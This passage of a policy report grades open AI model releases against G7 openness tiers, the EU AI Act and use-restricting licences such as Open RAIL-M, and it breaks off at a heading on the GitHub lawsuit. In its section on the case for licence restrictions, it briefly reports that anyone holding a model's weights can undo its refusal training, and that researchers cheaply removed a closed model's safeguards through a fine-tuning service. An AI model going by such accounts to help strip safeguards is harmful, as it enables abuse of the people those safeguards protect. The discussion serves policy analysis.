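The Vision also doesn't specify who decides whether sharing is impossible, so in practice the developer does. In its glossary, the description of withheld data "must should include" the data's origin, selection, labelling and filtering, a drafting error that leaves unclear whether these details are compulsory. A public body that copies the passage into a contract should keep only "must".

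### The Linux Foundation's 17 components

The Linux Foundation, an industry-funded non-profit that hosts many free software projects, published a more detailed scheme in 2024. Its Model Openness Framework divides a release into 17 components, two of them optional, and sorts releases into three classes. Each class includes the requirements of the one above it in the table.

| Class | What it requires |
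| --- | --- |
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and its data; sample outputs are optional |
| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data and supporting libraries |
| I, Open Science | Also the training data, the code that prepared it, checkpoints and a research paper; metadata is optional |

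*The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by RedMonk, an analyst firm that follows software developers, finds the framework and the G7's scheme similar in purpose but the G7's much simpler. Their minimum requirements also differ. The framework's lowest class requires a good deal of documentation but no code for running the model, whereas the G7's Open Weights tier requires that code but no documentation, so a developer could meet either standard without meeting the other.

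The framework has no class for a model under a restrictive licence. It also gives credit for training code without training data, while the G7 gives that credit only if the developer can't share the data. The 17 components make a good checklist for someone preparing a release, but people reading a label on a download page will probably remember four tiers at most.

### How to grade a release

A grader needs the developer's files more than its announcement. The work goes in this order:

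1. List the parts. Start with the five G7 components, and add checkpoints, evaluation code and documentation if you need them. Note the exact model and version. If the developer fine-tuned someone else's model, add that model to the list.
2. Find the licence on each part and read the file itself. Look for limits on revenue, number of users, country or purpose. Some licences refer to a separate policy on a website, which the developer may be able to change later, so save a dated copy. Check that the licence of any underlying model allows the new one.
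3. Check that the files exist. Open the repositories, confirm that the weights load, and see whether the "training code" covers the original training or only fine-tuning. For data, download a sample and compare its size and contents with the description.
4. Assign the highest tier whose requirements the release meets in full. Record what is missing and the date, because developers add files and change licences.

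The third step decides many borderline cases. RedMonk notes that IBM publishes detailed documentation of its training methods but not the code, and that Meta released scripts for fine-tuning its Llama models but not the code that trained them. DeepSeek went further by publishing code for reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards good answers) and distillation (in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output), but it still left out part of the process. None of the three reaches the G7's second tier, though someone studying DeepSeek's methods has much more to work with than the label "Open Weights" suggests.

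### Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Olmicro

The licence file in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the repository of a large Chinese language model, opens much like the MIT License. Anyone may use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model. Then it sets conditions for large companies:

- A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Such a business gives customers access to language models with real control over the inputs, settings or training data.
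- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

Neither condition applies to purely internal use or to access through Moonshot and its certified partners.

虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese article on the new licences, points out that the first threshold is based on a company's total size, not what it earns from Kimi. A start-up that makes $19 million a year entirely from hosting models stays below it, but a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue would need an agreement as soon as it had its first Kimi customer. The cloud company would also need an agreement to put K3 into a customer-service product even if it hosted only other developers' models, because the condition doesn't require its hosting business to use K3.

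These terms make K3 a Weights Available model. The licence mentions training code among the materials it covers, but that doesn't show that Moonshot published any, and the grade would be the same if it had. Most users will never notice the restrictions. Even SiliconFlow, China's largest independent supplier of model output, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, according to 虎嗅网.

Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, must be graded separately. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights appeared in early November, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a custom licence named after the model. Neither list the Vision cites includes a licence written for one model, so K3.1 Pro also starts as Weights Available. A company should read the new licence before using the model, since Moonshot has tightened its terms before. Willison (2026),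 in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, traces the change from Kimi K2's July 2025 licence, a modified MIT License that only required large products to display the model's name.

DeepSeek V4-Pro is easier to grade. According to 虎嗅网, DeepSeek kept it under the ordinary MIT License, which companies of any size can use. V4-Pro is an Open Weights model because its release lacks the full training code. When DeepSeek sharply raised its peak-hour prices in 2026, the licence still allowed customers to run the model themselves or hire another host.

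The best candidate for the top tier is Olmicro, the newest release in Ai2's Olmo family. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, presents five "fully open" language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, along with checkpoints, training code and evaluations. らぼまる's *Olmicro 2.7B、モデルや学習データを公開 同サイズに匹敵しトークン減* (2026), a Japanese news item, cites Ai2 as saying that it also released the training data, and advises commercial users to check the licence.

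| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Olmicro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | Custom, with revenue thresholds | MIT | Check every part separately |
| Weights and deployment code | Available | Available | Available |
| Training code | Mentioned in the licence | DeepSeek has published parts of its methods | Announced |
| Training data | Not among the materials licensed | Not released | Announced |
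| G7 tier | Weights Available | Open Weights | Open Source AI with Open Data, if every licence is open |

The data licence is the hardest part of Olmicro's grade. The OSI's list contains software licences, so a grader has to judge a data licence by its terms. A licence on a collection of web pages also may not cover the copyright in each page. A strict grader could refuse the top tier over this, but that would exclude nearly every language model trained on the web. It seems more useful to award the top tier and record the doubt about copyright, because outsiders can still inspect what the model learned from. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes such inspection as a purpose of the earlier release and presents that release as traceable back to its training data.

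Some models sit between tiers even after a careful check. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their training data. Even if all the licences are open and the training code is complete, their grade depends on why Nvidia held back each missing dataset. Nemotron can still be Open Source AI if a supplier's contract forbids sharing a dataset, but if Nvidia simply prefers to keep it, Nemotron is an Open Weights model, the same grade as a release with no data.

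### What the surveys counted

RedMonk applied the G7's tiers to a sample of models it had been tracking in 2026. The sample included 28 closed models and 40 with downloadable weights. Half of those 40 were Weights Available, half were Open Weights, and none reached the top two tiers. RedMonk calls the sample large and representative, but it left out Olmo and Pythia, which publish their data, because they weren't competitive with the models it tracked. The absence of models in the top two tiers therefore shows that leading developers withhold training data or code, but not whether anyone can build a fully open model.

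*The state of open source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, used a similar method and reached a similar result. It examined 16 notable releases and found that none supplied the "data recipe" that the OSI asks for. The ten criteria printed beside this finding come from the OSI's definition for ordinary software, which doesn't mention training data, so a reader can't use them to check the result. The introduction also praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code, so if both statements are right, that model can't be among the 16.

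In May 2026, roughly one in five models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, had an open source licence. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) scanned about 2.9 million models there that month and found that almost 70% had no licence. More than two-thirds of the rest had one approved by the OSI, most often the permissive Apache License.

An earlier study looked only at models described as open. Gabriel Toscano, a Duke University student working with the OSI, searched Hugging Face for the word "open" and collected about 20,000 models. Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), a summary of his talk, gives the share without a licence as about half in one place and nearly 60% in another. The higher figure fits his published data, in which 58% had an "unknown" licence. Toscano thought he had covered about a tenth of the site, but the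 share was probably closer to 1%, judging by RedMonk's count seven months later. He presented an update at the same conference in 2026.

Both Hugging Face studies relied on the information that developers enter when they upload a model. A developer may put a licence in the files but leave the form blank, which would make the unlicensed share look too high. Many uploads are also student exercises or slight variations of existing models, and almost nobody downloads them. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, had downloadable weights. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but a few popular models matter more than two million unlicensed ones.

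### Labels that promise too much

The Vision warns against "open washing", in which a company takes credit for openness that its release doesn't provide. Custom licences make this easy. Toscano found that many of them use the language of open source to grant the rights to use, study, modify and share a model, then limit those rights further down. The licence for some Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, restricts products with more than 100 million users. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU.

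A familiar licence name can also mislead. Some Kimi and Mistral models carry a "Modified MIT License", which RedMonk says is neither open source nor MIT because of the modifications. An automated scan that searches for "MIT" may miss this. RedMonk also found models released under an Apache License by developers who had trained them using Llama and had no right to offer those terms. A company that trusts such a label may unknowingly break Meta's licence, so the grading procedure includes the underlying model.

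A model family's name is also an unreliable guide to openness, because models in the same family can be released on different terms. 虎嗅网 reports that Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under the Apache License but set conditions on its larger Qwen3.8-Max. A news story about "the open source Qwen" could be accurate for the smaller model but mislead a company that wants to use the larger one.

Sometimes people just use the same label differently. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source". Lambert would agree with that label, since he calls a model open weights if anyone may download and run it. The G7's definition of Open Weights AI, however, requires an open source licence, which K3 lacks. Moonshot isn't deceiving anyone, but a buyer who knows only the G7's definition would expect more freedom than K3's licence gives. Until one meaning prevails,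 a developer should name the licence in the label, as in "open weights under the MIT License".

### What openness changes under European law

Calling a model free can also remove legal duties. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate exemptions for free AI systems and free general-purpose models. This report describes the original rules, but the EU amended the Act in 2026, and the consolidated text contains the current ones.

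An AI system released under a free and open source licence generally falls outside the Act. The exemption does not cover prohibited practices, high-risk systems or systems subject to the Act's transparency rules, such as chatbots, whose users must be told they are talking to a machine. The hospital in Porto could not use the exemption for its pneumonia model, because software that diagnoses disease will usually be high-risk.

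A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, as large language models can. Its developer normally has four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation for regulators
- to give information to companies that build on the model
- to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- to publish a summary of the training content

The exemption for free models removes the first two requirements, but the copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory. To qualify, the developer must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and publish its weights along with information about its architecture and use.

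The legal line therefore runs roughly between what the G7 calls Weights Available and Open Weights. Ai2 gets no further exemption for publishing its training data. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it limits a model to research, restricts companies above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Kimi K3's revenue threshold looks very similar, so Moonshot probably can't claim the exemption for that model. Under the Act's recitals, developers who charge for a model can't claim the exemption either.

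Even a fully free model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, though the developer may contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. The developer of any model in this category has all four duties and must also test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

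The largest Olmo 3 model is below that threshold. The 1,024 chips that Ai2 used can each do at most about 10^15 calculations a second, so even 56 days at full speed would total about 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost 90 times as many as the Olmo model, and may well be above the threshold. If so, Moonshot could not regain the exemption by switching to the MIT License.

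### A scale or a yes-or-no test

RedMonk thinks the G7 has made the argument over "open source AI" largely irrelevant. No single definition can satisfy both those who insist on published data and those who want an exception. A scale lets both sides describe the same model accurately without settling whether it is "open source." If no leading model reaches the top two tiers, "open weights" becomes the ordinary term and "open source" can again refer to source code.

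RedMonk welcomes this result, but a scale gives developers less reason to drop their restrictions. The old name gave them something to aim for, because a company had to drop its restrictions to call its program open source. On a scale, every release has a respectable place. Moonshot can keep its revenue threshold and still have an official label, and a company near the bottom may advertise that its model is "on the G7 openness scale". The Vision sensibly tries to prevent this by keeping the word "open" out of its lowest tier.

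The tiers also combine what users may do and what they have received into a single ranking. The Porto hospital could use the records for the university's research-only model to find a labelling error, but it might not be allowed to use the model on patients. With the company's MIT-licensed weights, it could treat patients immediately but might never find out where an error came from. The tiers rank the company's model higher, which is the wrong order for a hospital that mainly wants to investigate errors.

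Decisions still need a yes or a no, since the AI Act either exempts a developer or doesn't, and a funder either pays or refuses. But a funder can set different tests for different purposes, as long as each test specifies components rather than labels. A city that wants a chatbot for its library website could require only the weights and deployment code under an open source licence. A health ministry could also require the training code and either the training records or supervised access to them, along with the right to have an independent expert check that these are the records the developer used.

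## Deciding whether to forbid harmful uses

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 restricts large companies to protect Moonshot's income. Other developers forbid uses such as surveillance or disinformation because they fear their models will be used to hurt people. Even with a good reason, a use restriction conflicts with freedom 0 and puts a model in the G7's lowest tier. Many AI developers think the restriction is worthwhile despite these drawbacks.

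### Why freedom 0 has no exceptions

Stallman explains in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that freedom 0 does not exempt anyone from the law. Someone who commits fraud with a free program can still go to prison, so a licence clause against fraud would add nothing. He objects to developers adding their own prohibitions. He thinks they should not control what people do with a text editor or kernel, just as a pen company should not control what its customers write, even though some will write horrible things. A developer who can forbid certain uses has power over users, even if the first prohibition is sensible.

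Prohibitions would also multiply, because people disagree about what is harmful. The animal rights group PETA once proposed a licence against causing pain to animals with backbones. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals and has backed efforts to get armies to use free software, so he would reject both that licence and one that banned military use. He imagines a program whose licence allows it to process any vegetable except spinach. An operating system contains hundreds of components that call on one another, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, users would have to check them all before every job. He expects most would switch to proprietary systems instead.

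Real licences already conflict in this way. The hospital in Porto wants to read chest X-rays. The Open RAIL-M License (2022) from BigScience, the research collaboration behind the BLOOM language model, forbids "medical results interpretation" even if a radiologist checks every result. The *Responsible AI Source Code License* (2022), listed in the ScanCode LicenseDB catalogue, forbids diagnosis only "without human oversight", which seems to suit the hospital. But its ban on surveillance also covers inferring a person's medical conditions, except to make software and hardware more accessible, so read literally it forbids a pneumonia detector.

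The lists are less odd than the spinach example. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licences had clauses against discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

Stallman's last objection is that copyright, on which free licences depend, is a poor tool for policing conduct. He asks whether readers would like books to restrict how they may use the information inside. A developer also needs a court to enforce a licence. A state that tortures prisoners will ignore the licence on its software. If the developer sued, Stallman expects an American court would dismiss the case on grounds of national security, as courts have done with suits by torture victims.

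The argument about power will not convince someone who sees nothing wrong with a developer forbidding torture. The practical objections are harder to answer because they apply even to a ban that everyone supports. The Ethical Source movement tried to restrict freedom 0 for ordinary software, but The Turing Way's *'Ethical Source'* describes its adoption as relatively limited. AI developers have been far more receptive to such restrictions.

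### The case for restrictions

A model can help a blackmailer much more than a text editor can. Henderson and Lemley (2024) note in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that people have modified open image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. Henderson and Lemley cite one experiment in which removing 3% of a model's weights was enough to do so.

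Released weights also can't be recalled, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off an abusive customer. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a guide to the licence for a family of code-writing models, acknowledges that a downloaded model has no built-in way to restrict it.

McDuff and colleagues add that laws take years to pass, while new models appear every month. Developers may also know about weaknesses that no general law would mention. For example, a translation model that makes many errors is fine for a holiday menu but dangerous for a medical document. Without restrictive licences, a developer worried about dangerous uses must either release the model with no restrictions or keep it private. The four researchers McDuff and colleagues interviewed had all felt this conflict, but they had all chosen restrictive licences, so they don't represent developers in general.

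The risk of misuse is a good reason to think hard before releasing a model, but a weaker reason to attach a list of prohibitions to it. A blackmailer gets the same file whether the model is released under a restrictive licence or the MIT License. If the model is too dangerous for blackmailers to have, the developer shouldn't publish the weights under any licence.

Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent all misuse either. OpenAI found propagandists for foreign governments using its closed models, and researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards from one of these models for less than a dollar. Safeguards also can't identify some harmful output from its text alone, because a model that can write a polite email from a bank can write a phishing email that reads the same.

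Henderson and Lemley's examples date from 2024 or earlier. Models have become much more capable since, so a mistaken release can do more damage. Licences are no better at undoing that damage, but they can still influence people who have something to lose. A large company's lawyers will probably read the terms before its engineers build on a model, and may stop a project that violates them.

### How Responsible AI Licenses work

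The RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group founded in 2019, promotes Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). The group's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines these as licences that forbid certain uses and require anyone who passes on the work, or anything derived from it, to impose at least the same restrictions. "Open" in the name means the work is free of charge and others may redistribute it on their own terms, provided they keep the restrictions. A letter at the end of the name shows what the restrictions cover, such as M for a model or S for source code.

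BigScience's Open RAIL-M lists 13 forbidden uses in an attachment and binds later users through two clauses:

- Clause 4a requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreement and to notify recipients.
- Clause 5 requires them to make their users comply.

These duties apply more widely than those of the GPL. Offering the model through a website counts as distribution, and derivatives include both fine-tuned copies and separate models trained on the original model's output to perform similarly.

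The RAIL Initiative compares the second clause's effect to copyleft. The mechanism is similar, but RAIL passes on prohibitions instead of freedoms. OpenRAIL licences also don't require anyone to supply source code. A company may fine-tune an OpenRAIL model, keep its changes secret and sell the result, as long as its customers accept the prohibitions.

### Acceptable-use policies

Many companies instead publish an acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden uses that may or may not be part of the licence. A company that hosts its model can partly enforce this policy by reviewing suspicious requests and closing accounts. When people download the weights, enforcement depends on the law, because the company usually can't see what they do with their copies.

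*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found an acceptable-use policy for 106 of them (21.2%). This count includes RAIL models and models such as Meta's Llama, whose custom licence incorporates the policy. It excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, because neither their licences nor their descriptions mentioned Alibaba's usage policy. Including them would have raised the share to about 40%.

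Qwen shows the problem with a separate policy. Most of its models in the sample were under the Apache License, which permits any use and doesn't require users to accept further terms. Someone who downloads the weights may never learn of the policy, and American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to. Even a user who knows about the policy can argue that the licence already permitted their use.

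Chae and colleagues propose to solve this by attaching the policy to a revised Apache License, which would make the developer's wishes clear but also make the licence nonfree. A developer who prefers to keep an ordinary free licence can publish the same list as advice and state that it isn't binding.

### The Free Software Foundation's judgement

A Free Software Foundation post, dated 23 April 2026 in wxie's *RAIL* (2026), calls RAIL nonfree and unethical. RAIL is nonfree by the definition of free software, and its supporters don't dispute this. The RAIL Initiative states that these are not open source licences.

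The FSF objects to Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) for several reasons, which Slashdot quotes at length. A developer can still use a RAIL licence to exercise power over users, even though the licence forbids a list of harmful purposes. The licences also don't require developers to release the training data and source code that people need to control their computing, yet their name suggests that the ethical problems have been dealt with. Denying people a program also prevents them from using it for the common good. To reduce social injustice, the FSF recommends government and community support for tools that respect freedom, strong copyleft, and handing copyrights to organizations that can afford to enforce copyleft.

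The complaint about missing source code is weaker than the others. The MIT License doesn't require source code either, and the GNU Project considers permissive licences ethical. The complaint is still fair as a warning about the label, because a buyer could easily assume that a "responsible" licence reflects how the developer built the model.

RAIL's creators do not seem to have answered the post directly, but their earlier writings contain a reply. They present restrictions as optional for developers and recommend an ordinary open source licence for models unlikely to cause harm. BigCode argues that creators should do as much as they can to prevent harm from their work while still releasing it. The Open Source Initiative panel proposal *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* states their central point, that openness is valuable for innovation but does nothing about negligent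 or malicious use.

Readers of Slashdot raised a different objection, that the GPL restricts people too. It does, but its conditions mostly concern what people owe others when they pass on the program. A weapons maker and a children's hospital have the same rights and duties under the GPL. RAIL's supporters would say this equal treatment is the problem with the GPL.

The two sides therefore disagree more about who should decide which uses to forbid than about facts. The FSF would leave harmful conduct to the law and give developers no say in it, while RAIL's proponents think that developers must act where the law is late or weak. The proponents' case depends heavily on whether the clauses work.

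### A ban on surveillance from developer to user

Suppose a university lab publishes a model that tracks people in video recordings. The lab starts with the text of the Open RAIL-M license, whose attachment forbids several uses in law enforcement but doesn't mention surveillance by name. It adds a ban from the Responsible AI Source Code License on working out anyone's identity or location. A software firm fine-tunes the model to count shoppers and sells its copy to a chain of shops in Illinois. The chain uses it to recognize individual customers and track them from branch to branch.

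| Step | Possible breach | Who could notice | Who could sue, and for what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab publishes the model | None, since the lab needs no licence for its own work and could even sell surveillance itself | Nobody | Nobody, under the licence |
| The firm sells a fine-tuned copy | It leaves the ban out of its contract with the chain | Anyone who compares the two sets of terms, if the firm says which model it started from | The lab, for copyright infringement or breach of contract; it could seek an order to stop sales, and damages |
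| The chain follows its customers | It uses the model for a forbidden purpose | The chain's staff, and the firm if it hosts the model | The firm, for breach of its sales contract, if that contains the ban; the lab, for infringement, or for breach of contract if the chain accepted the lab's terms |

The firm's breach is the easiest to detect, and licence terms are often lost at this point. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When a model went into an application, permissive terms replaced restrictive clauses in 35.5% of cases. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found a compliance risk or a conflict in licence labels for 55.46% of the models it analysed, including Llama derivatives labelled with the Apache License, though many of these models just lacked licence information.

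These figures don't show how many people broke a licence. Open RAIL-M lets the firm choose another licence if it keeps the restrictions, and those restrictions may appear in a separate contract rather than on the label. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) sensibly treats a change from RAIL to another licence as a sign of risk rather than proof of a violation.

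If the lab spots the omission, it can write to the firm or ask the website hosting the copy to take the copy down. The RAIL Initiative recommends a friendly conversation before going to court. That may well work with a firm that made a mistake, but it doesn't affect the copy already on the chain's computers.

The lab might find in court that it has nothing to license. Henderson and Lemley think American copyright law probably doesn't protect weights, because they are functional numbers produced by an automated process. No American court had settled the question when Chae and colleagues wrote in 2026. If Henderson and Lemley are right, the reasoning of *Jacobsen v. Katzer* doesn't help the lab, because there is no copyright for the chain to infringe. The same doubt affects anyone who puts model weights under the GPL.

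That would leave contract law, which generally binds only people who made an agreement. The chain dealt with the firm and may never have seen the lab's terms. Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. The firm has a contract with the chain, but little reason to sue a paying customer. Mitchell points out in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* that the licence requires an "enforceable provision" without saying who may enforce it, or whether the firm must. He would add a duty to enforce the terms, a duty to report suspected violations to the upstream licensor, and a clear right for victims to sue.

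Without such a right, the shoppers would have to argue that the contract was partly for their benefit, much as the Software Freedom Conservancy argues against Vizio. They have a simpler option in Illinois, where the Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue a company that scans their faces without written consent. That claim doesn't depend on which model the chain used or what its licence allowed.

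A licensor could instead try to enforce the ban by technical means. After a breach, the Responsible AI Source Code License lets the licensor disable the software with "pre-installed" instructions, take back all copies and delete the data the user collected. Open RAIL-M also reserves a right to restrict use remotely. A licensor can do this only if it has built in a way to reach the user's copy, which Stallman calls a back door. The lab could then stop the shops from using its model to follow customers, but it could also switch off the model for any other user it suspected.

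### What the 2025 study measured

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, studied how people choose these restrictions and how widely they use them. In March 2024 the researchers, several of whom had helped develop RAIL, put a free licence generator online with 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. By May 2025 people had created 308 licences with it, not counting obvious tests. About half had customized clauses. Users most often picked restrictions on deception, breaking the law and malware, and least often picked restrictions on activities that risk death or injury.

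The researchers also checked 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. RAIL and similar licences accounted for 12.1% and open source licences for 61.5%. Those percentages must refer to the licensed models, since 61.5% of all the models would be more than 650,000. So roughly 79,000 models had use restrictions.

The paper describes this as growing adoption, but while the number of RAIL models nearly doubled between January 2024 and 2025, their share of models with a licence halved. The earlier study counted 41,700 RAIL models in January 2024, or 24.0% of those with a licence. That count excluded Llama 2, which the later study treats as part of the same family, so the real drop in share may have been larger.

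Some developers later dropped their restrictions. DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT License. Ai2 first published Dolma, its collection of training text, under a licence with use restrictions, then moved it to an open data licence. This change enabled Ai2 to release the OLMo models, which were trained on Dolma, under the Apache License. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, moved from a restrictive licence to an open one, then returned to a restrictive one.

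The study reports no violation rate because hardly anyone can measure one. It describes tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking". A code scanner can find a licensed program inside a product, but it can't show whether the owner uses it to count shoppers or to follow them. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public site for complaints and hidden marks that would help trace a model or its output, though tracing would show the lab only that the shops had its model, not what they did with it.

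They also acknowledge that courts had not tested the clauses. By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley had found no case in which a model developer had gone beyond suspending accounts and sued to enforce its terms, despite widespread and obvious violations. The clauses may still have deterred some companies, but nobody has measured that. There is thus little evidence that the clauses work, but they certainly burden law-abiding users, who have to read the lists and obey them.

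### Limiting harm without restricting the licence

Public law applies even to people who never saw a licence. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The city could sue without owning the models or tracing their licences. The EU's AI Act also bans some uses, including most live facial recognition by police in public places. Courts can punish such conduct and order it to stop, but they act slowly and struggle to reach anonymous offenders or people abroad. People also can't rely on the law when the government is the offender, as in Stallman's example of torture, although a licence doesn't help there either.

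A law can also interfere with free licences if it makes developers police their users. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative AI to put hidden markers in its output so that others can recognize it. Developers must also require licensees by contract to keep this function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has removed it. In July 2026, the legislature was considering a bill, SB 1000, that would shorten this to 72 hours. GitHub and other companies objected that free licences are irrevocable.

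Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, calls this misdirection. A company that distributes a model under the MIT License may add the terms that the law requires. Under the GPL, a company that can't satisfy both the law and the licence must stop distributing the model. He makes a good case that the law and the licences can coexist in principle, but users would receive either a model with a restriction or no model at all. The legislature could avoid this problem by making it illegal to remove the markers, as it does with fraud, instead of requiring licence terms that forbid it.

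Staged release gives a developer time to find dangers before it gives up control. A few outside testers use the model on the developer's servers, followed by a larger group, and the developer publishes the weights only if the results are reassuring. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration described this option in 2024. If testers find that the model gives useful help with weapons, the developer can keep it private or retrain it. Until the last stage, though, nobody outside has the four freedoms, and the developer chooses who gets early access. After publication, the developer can no longer do anything about a danger that the testers missed.

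Removing material from training changes what the model can do for everyone, including people who ignore licences. Stallman's essay is compatible with this, since he says developers may decide which features to write and may leave out any that lend themselves to uses they dislike. Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026.

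A model that is good at programming can evidently work out much of what it wasn't taught about hacking. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune it on the missing material, though that takes effort and skill that a casual attacker may lack. Removal may work better for knowledge that a model can't easily deduce, such as the details of a dangerous laboratory procedure. Removal can't stop the shops from following their customers, because a model needs much the same skills to count people as to follow them. It also takes knowledge away from defenders, who study attacks to stop them. A developer that removes material should say what it removed, so that a hospital's security team doesn't rely on the model to recognize attacks it knows little about.

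The operator of a shared system can also forbid harmful uses of that system while leaving the software free. Freedom 0 applies to a user's own copy of a program and gives nobody a right to use someone else's computer. A city library can offer a free model on its website, forbid patrons to harass people with it, and close the accounts of those who do. A patron who objects to the rule can still download the model and run it at home, where only the law limits its use.

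## Handling AI training and AI-written code

AI developers have trained their models on a great deal of free software, and people now use those models to write code for free software projects. This raises three legal questions for a project under the GPL. Does a company need the permission granted by the GPL to train a model on the project's code? Does the GPL then cover the model, or the code it writes? And when a contributor submits code that a model wrote, can the project license it under the GPL?

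The answers depend on one another less than people assume. A lawfully trained model can still produce a copy of somebody's program, and code that nobody owns can infringe the copyright in other code.

### Whether training needs the licence

Free licences allow people to use a program for any purpose, and the GPL's conditions mostly apply when someone passes on a copy. A 2023 note by the American law firm Skadden, *ruling on motion to dismiss sheds light*, explains that the programmers who sued GitHub over its coding assistant therefore could not claim that training on their code infringed copyright. The owner of proprietary code might be able to make that claim.

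It is harder to say whether a company has any obligations when it sells access to the model or publishes the weights. In the United States, AI developers rely on fair use, a rule that lets people copy protected works without permission in some circumstances. Courts consider factors including the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market for the original. If training is fair use, the developer doesn't need the GPL's permission to copy the code, so the GPL's conditions don't apply.

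In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled largely in favour of developers that had trained language models on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found the training to be fair use but treated Anthropic's library of pirated copies separately. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta mainly because the authors offered too little evidence that the training harmed the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both decisions depended on the facts before each judge. The authors in the Meta case have asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

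The first appeals court to consider AI training and fair use ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, and based many of the questions in them on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. On 29 September 2026 the court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, emphasized that ROSS had wanted to compete directly and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She also noted that ROSS's program was not generative AI, because it only returned passages from existing judgments.

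Rights holders and their critics disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Madigan, who writes for a rights holders' group, titled his piece *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan will probably give the next important answer on fair use. He is hearing about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI, including those brought by the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. In September the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports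 that the US government is among those supporting OpenAI.

None of these cases is about copyleft. An author who gives a program away can't easily show market harm through lost sales, but could argue that a model may let a company avoid the GPL's terms by generating a substitute for a GPL program. The court in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* accepted that authors can have an economic interest in such terms. A copyleft author could try to combine this argument with the competition argument from the ROSS case.

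### The programmers who sued GitHub

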